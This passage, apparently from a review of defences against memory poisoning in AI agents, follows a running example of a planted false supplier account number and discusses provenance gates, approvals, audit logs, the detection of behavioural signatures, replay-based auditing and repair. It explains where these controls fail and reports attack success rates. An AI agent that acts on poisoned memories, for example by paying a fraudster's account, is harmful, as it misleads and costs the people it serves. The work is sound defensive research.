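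This ranking could hide the supplier's delivery times from the office assistant whenever the supplier's website was the only source. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories can be untrusted, without lowering their scores, but hasn't built or tested this. A gate on actions avoids the problem because the agent can still read the untrusted memory, but the memory can also still influence the agent's answers.

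### Failures that correct labels don't prevent

A trusted source can be wrong. If a fraudster phones an employee with a false account number and the employee tells the assistant to remember it, the assistant stores the number with the employee's authority.

Correct information can also go out of date. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document describing a payment procedure that is valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. If an employee had approved the procedure in June, the stored approval would be genuine but should no longer count. Xu and colleagues suggest approvals that expire or have a maximum amount, but didn't test them.

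Users may also approve requests without reading them. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Louck tested this, although both systems rely on approval when other evidence is missing. Xu and colleagues did, however, falsely mark 10% of confirmations as genuine, and attacks then succeeded in 8.8% of cases. A careless approval would have much the same effect as a forged one, so the risk probably rises with the number of routine requests employees must approve. Showing employees the old account number beside the new one, with the source of the change, would give them a better chance of noticing a problem.

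Missing labels cause the opposite problem. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the provenance information, PPMF still let through no attacks, but the share of legitimate actions it allowed fell to 81.4%. Staff in an office with unreliable labels would therefore get more approval requests, which could make them more likely to approve requests carelessly.

A false belief can also do harm when the assistant takes no guarded action. An employee might ask whether the supplier has changed banks, receive the false account number and pay through the bank's own website. The assistant has only answered a question, so no gate applies. Louck found that untrusted memories still often biased answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM. Displaying the source with the answer could help, but only if the employee checks it. Xu and colleagues add that their gate doesn't cover a series of low-risk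 actions that could together cause serious harm.

### Detecting an attack afterwards

When prevention fails, an administrator needs to find the planted memory and everything it affected. TMA-NM keeps a log of writes and decisions in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the code in the next one. MemLineage's log also records each deletion, so an intruder can't erase the history unnoticed. Removing TMA-NM's log didn't affect security or usefulness in Louck's tests, because the log is meant for investigating attacks.

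Another approach is to look for behavioural signatures, which are patterns in an agent's actions that suggest an attack. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied one such pattern, in which an agent reads its memory and then sends information out. In controlled tests where the agent could get the planted content only through a logged memory search, the pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks. The pattern disappears when the software places memories in the context window automatically, because the agent makes no search to log.

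The pattern is also common in ordinary work, such as looking up a client's preferences before emailing them. In tests covering 13 models, checking for it flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless activity. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most one alert in 26 would be real. Flagging unfamiliar recipients didn't solve the problem, because it also flagged all 129 legitimate business emails sent outside the company. Leong had earlier recommended the pattern as a first filter but has withdrawn that advice. The pattern may still help an investigator reconstruct an attack that someone has already noticed.

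*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known harmful action. It removes one retrieved memory at a time and repeats the task to see whether the harm disappears. It also looks for memories that contradict similar ones, then combines the two signals to rank the suspect memories. In the supplier example, removing the false note might return the assistant to the true account, which would identify the note as the cause.

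The method worked well against MINJA, the query-only attack. With GPT-4o, deleting the most suspicious memories reduced attack success from 70% to zero on general questions and from 83.3% to zero on a shopping task. Deleting the same number of memories at random did not help. However, the result depended on giving the replay signal a weight of 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, between 29% and 36% of attacks still succeeded. Tan and colleagues tested all these weights on the same tasks, so 0.6 might not be the best choice elsewhere.

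On the general questions, MemAudit removed the attack completely when 20% of memories were poisoned, but 60% of attacks still succeeded at 25%. At that level, the false memories supported one another, so removing one changed little. The method also can't start until someone notices the harm, and it may identify the wrong memory as the cause if the system didn't log what it retrieved.

### Removing what the claim affected

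Provenance records help here too, because an administrator can search for everything derived from the supplier's page instead of looking for suspicious wording. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for memory operations that includes such records. It compares ways of repairing a store with 30 planted entries, using a score that rewards removing false content, keeping useful content and preventing the false content from returning. Deleting everything and doing nothing both score zero. Detectors that examine only the text scored 0.036. Provenance records were the most effective tool measured, although the developers were testing a feature of their own format.

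Agents are less reliable when asked to clean up their own memories. In Chen and colleagues' tests of 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, agents removed the planted content while keeping the required memories in 56.1% of cases where poisoning had succeeded. Changing only the memory system altered the success rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

Deleting stored memories may not be enough if the agent is in the middle of a task. Lin and colleagues note that a plan or saved working state may still contain the information. An administrator who removes the false account should therefore also cancel any payment the assistant has already prepared.

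### How novelty gates affect these controls

The gate on actions works the same way whether or not the write gate favours novelty. TMA-NM bases a memory's authority on its source, so a false account number with the highest novelty score still can't direct a payment on its own. The same is true of PPMF and MemLineage, as long as their labels are intact. User approval and tamper-evident logs don't depend on novelty either.

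Other controls could work less well with a novelty gate, although nobody appears to have tested the combination. If a false account arrived first and the gate rejected the true one as redundant, ranking by trust would not help, because the store would contain no trusted alternative. MemAudit would also have fewer contradictions to find. A novelty gate can also increase the share of false memories in a store, which could bring the store closer to the point where MemAudit fails.

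TMA-NM keeps its own count of the independent sources that corroborate a memory, so later merging doesn't change the total. But a novelty gate may discard a second confirmation of an account number, for example, before the monitor records it. A developer could avoid this by recording the source of every duplicate, even when the gate discards the text.
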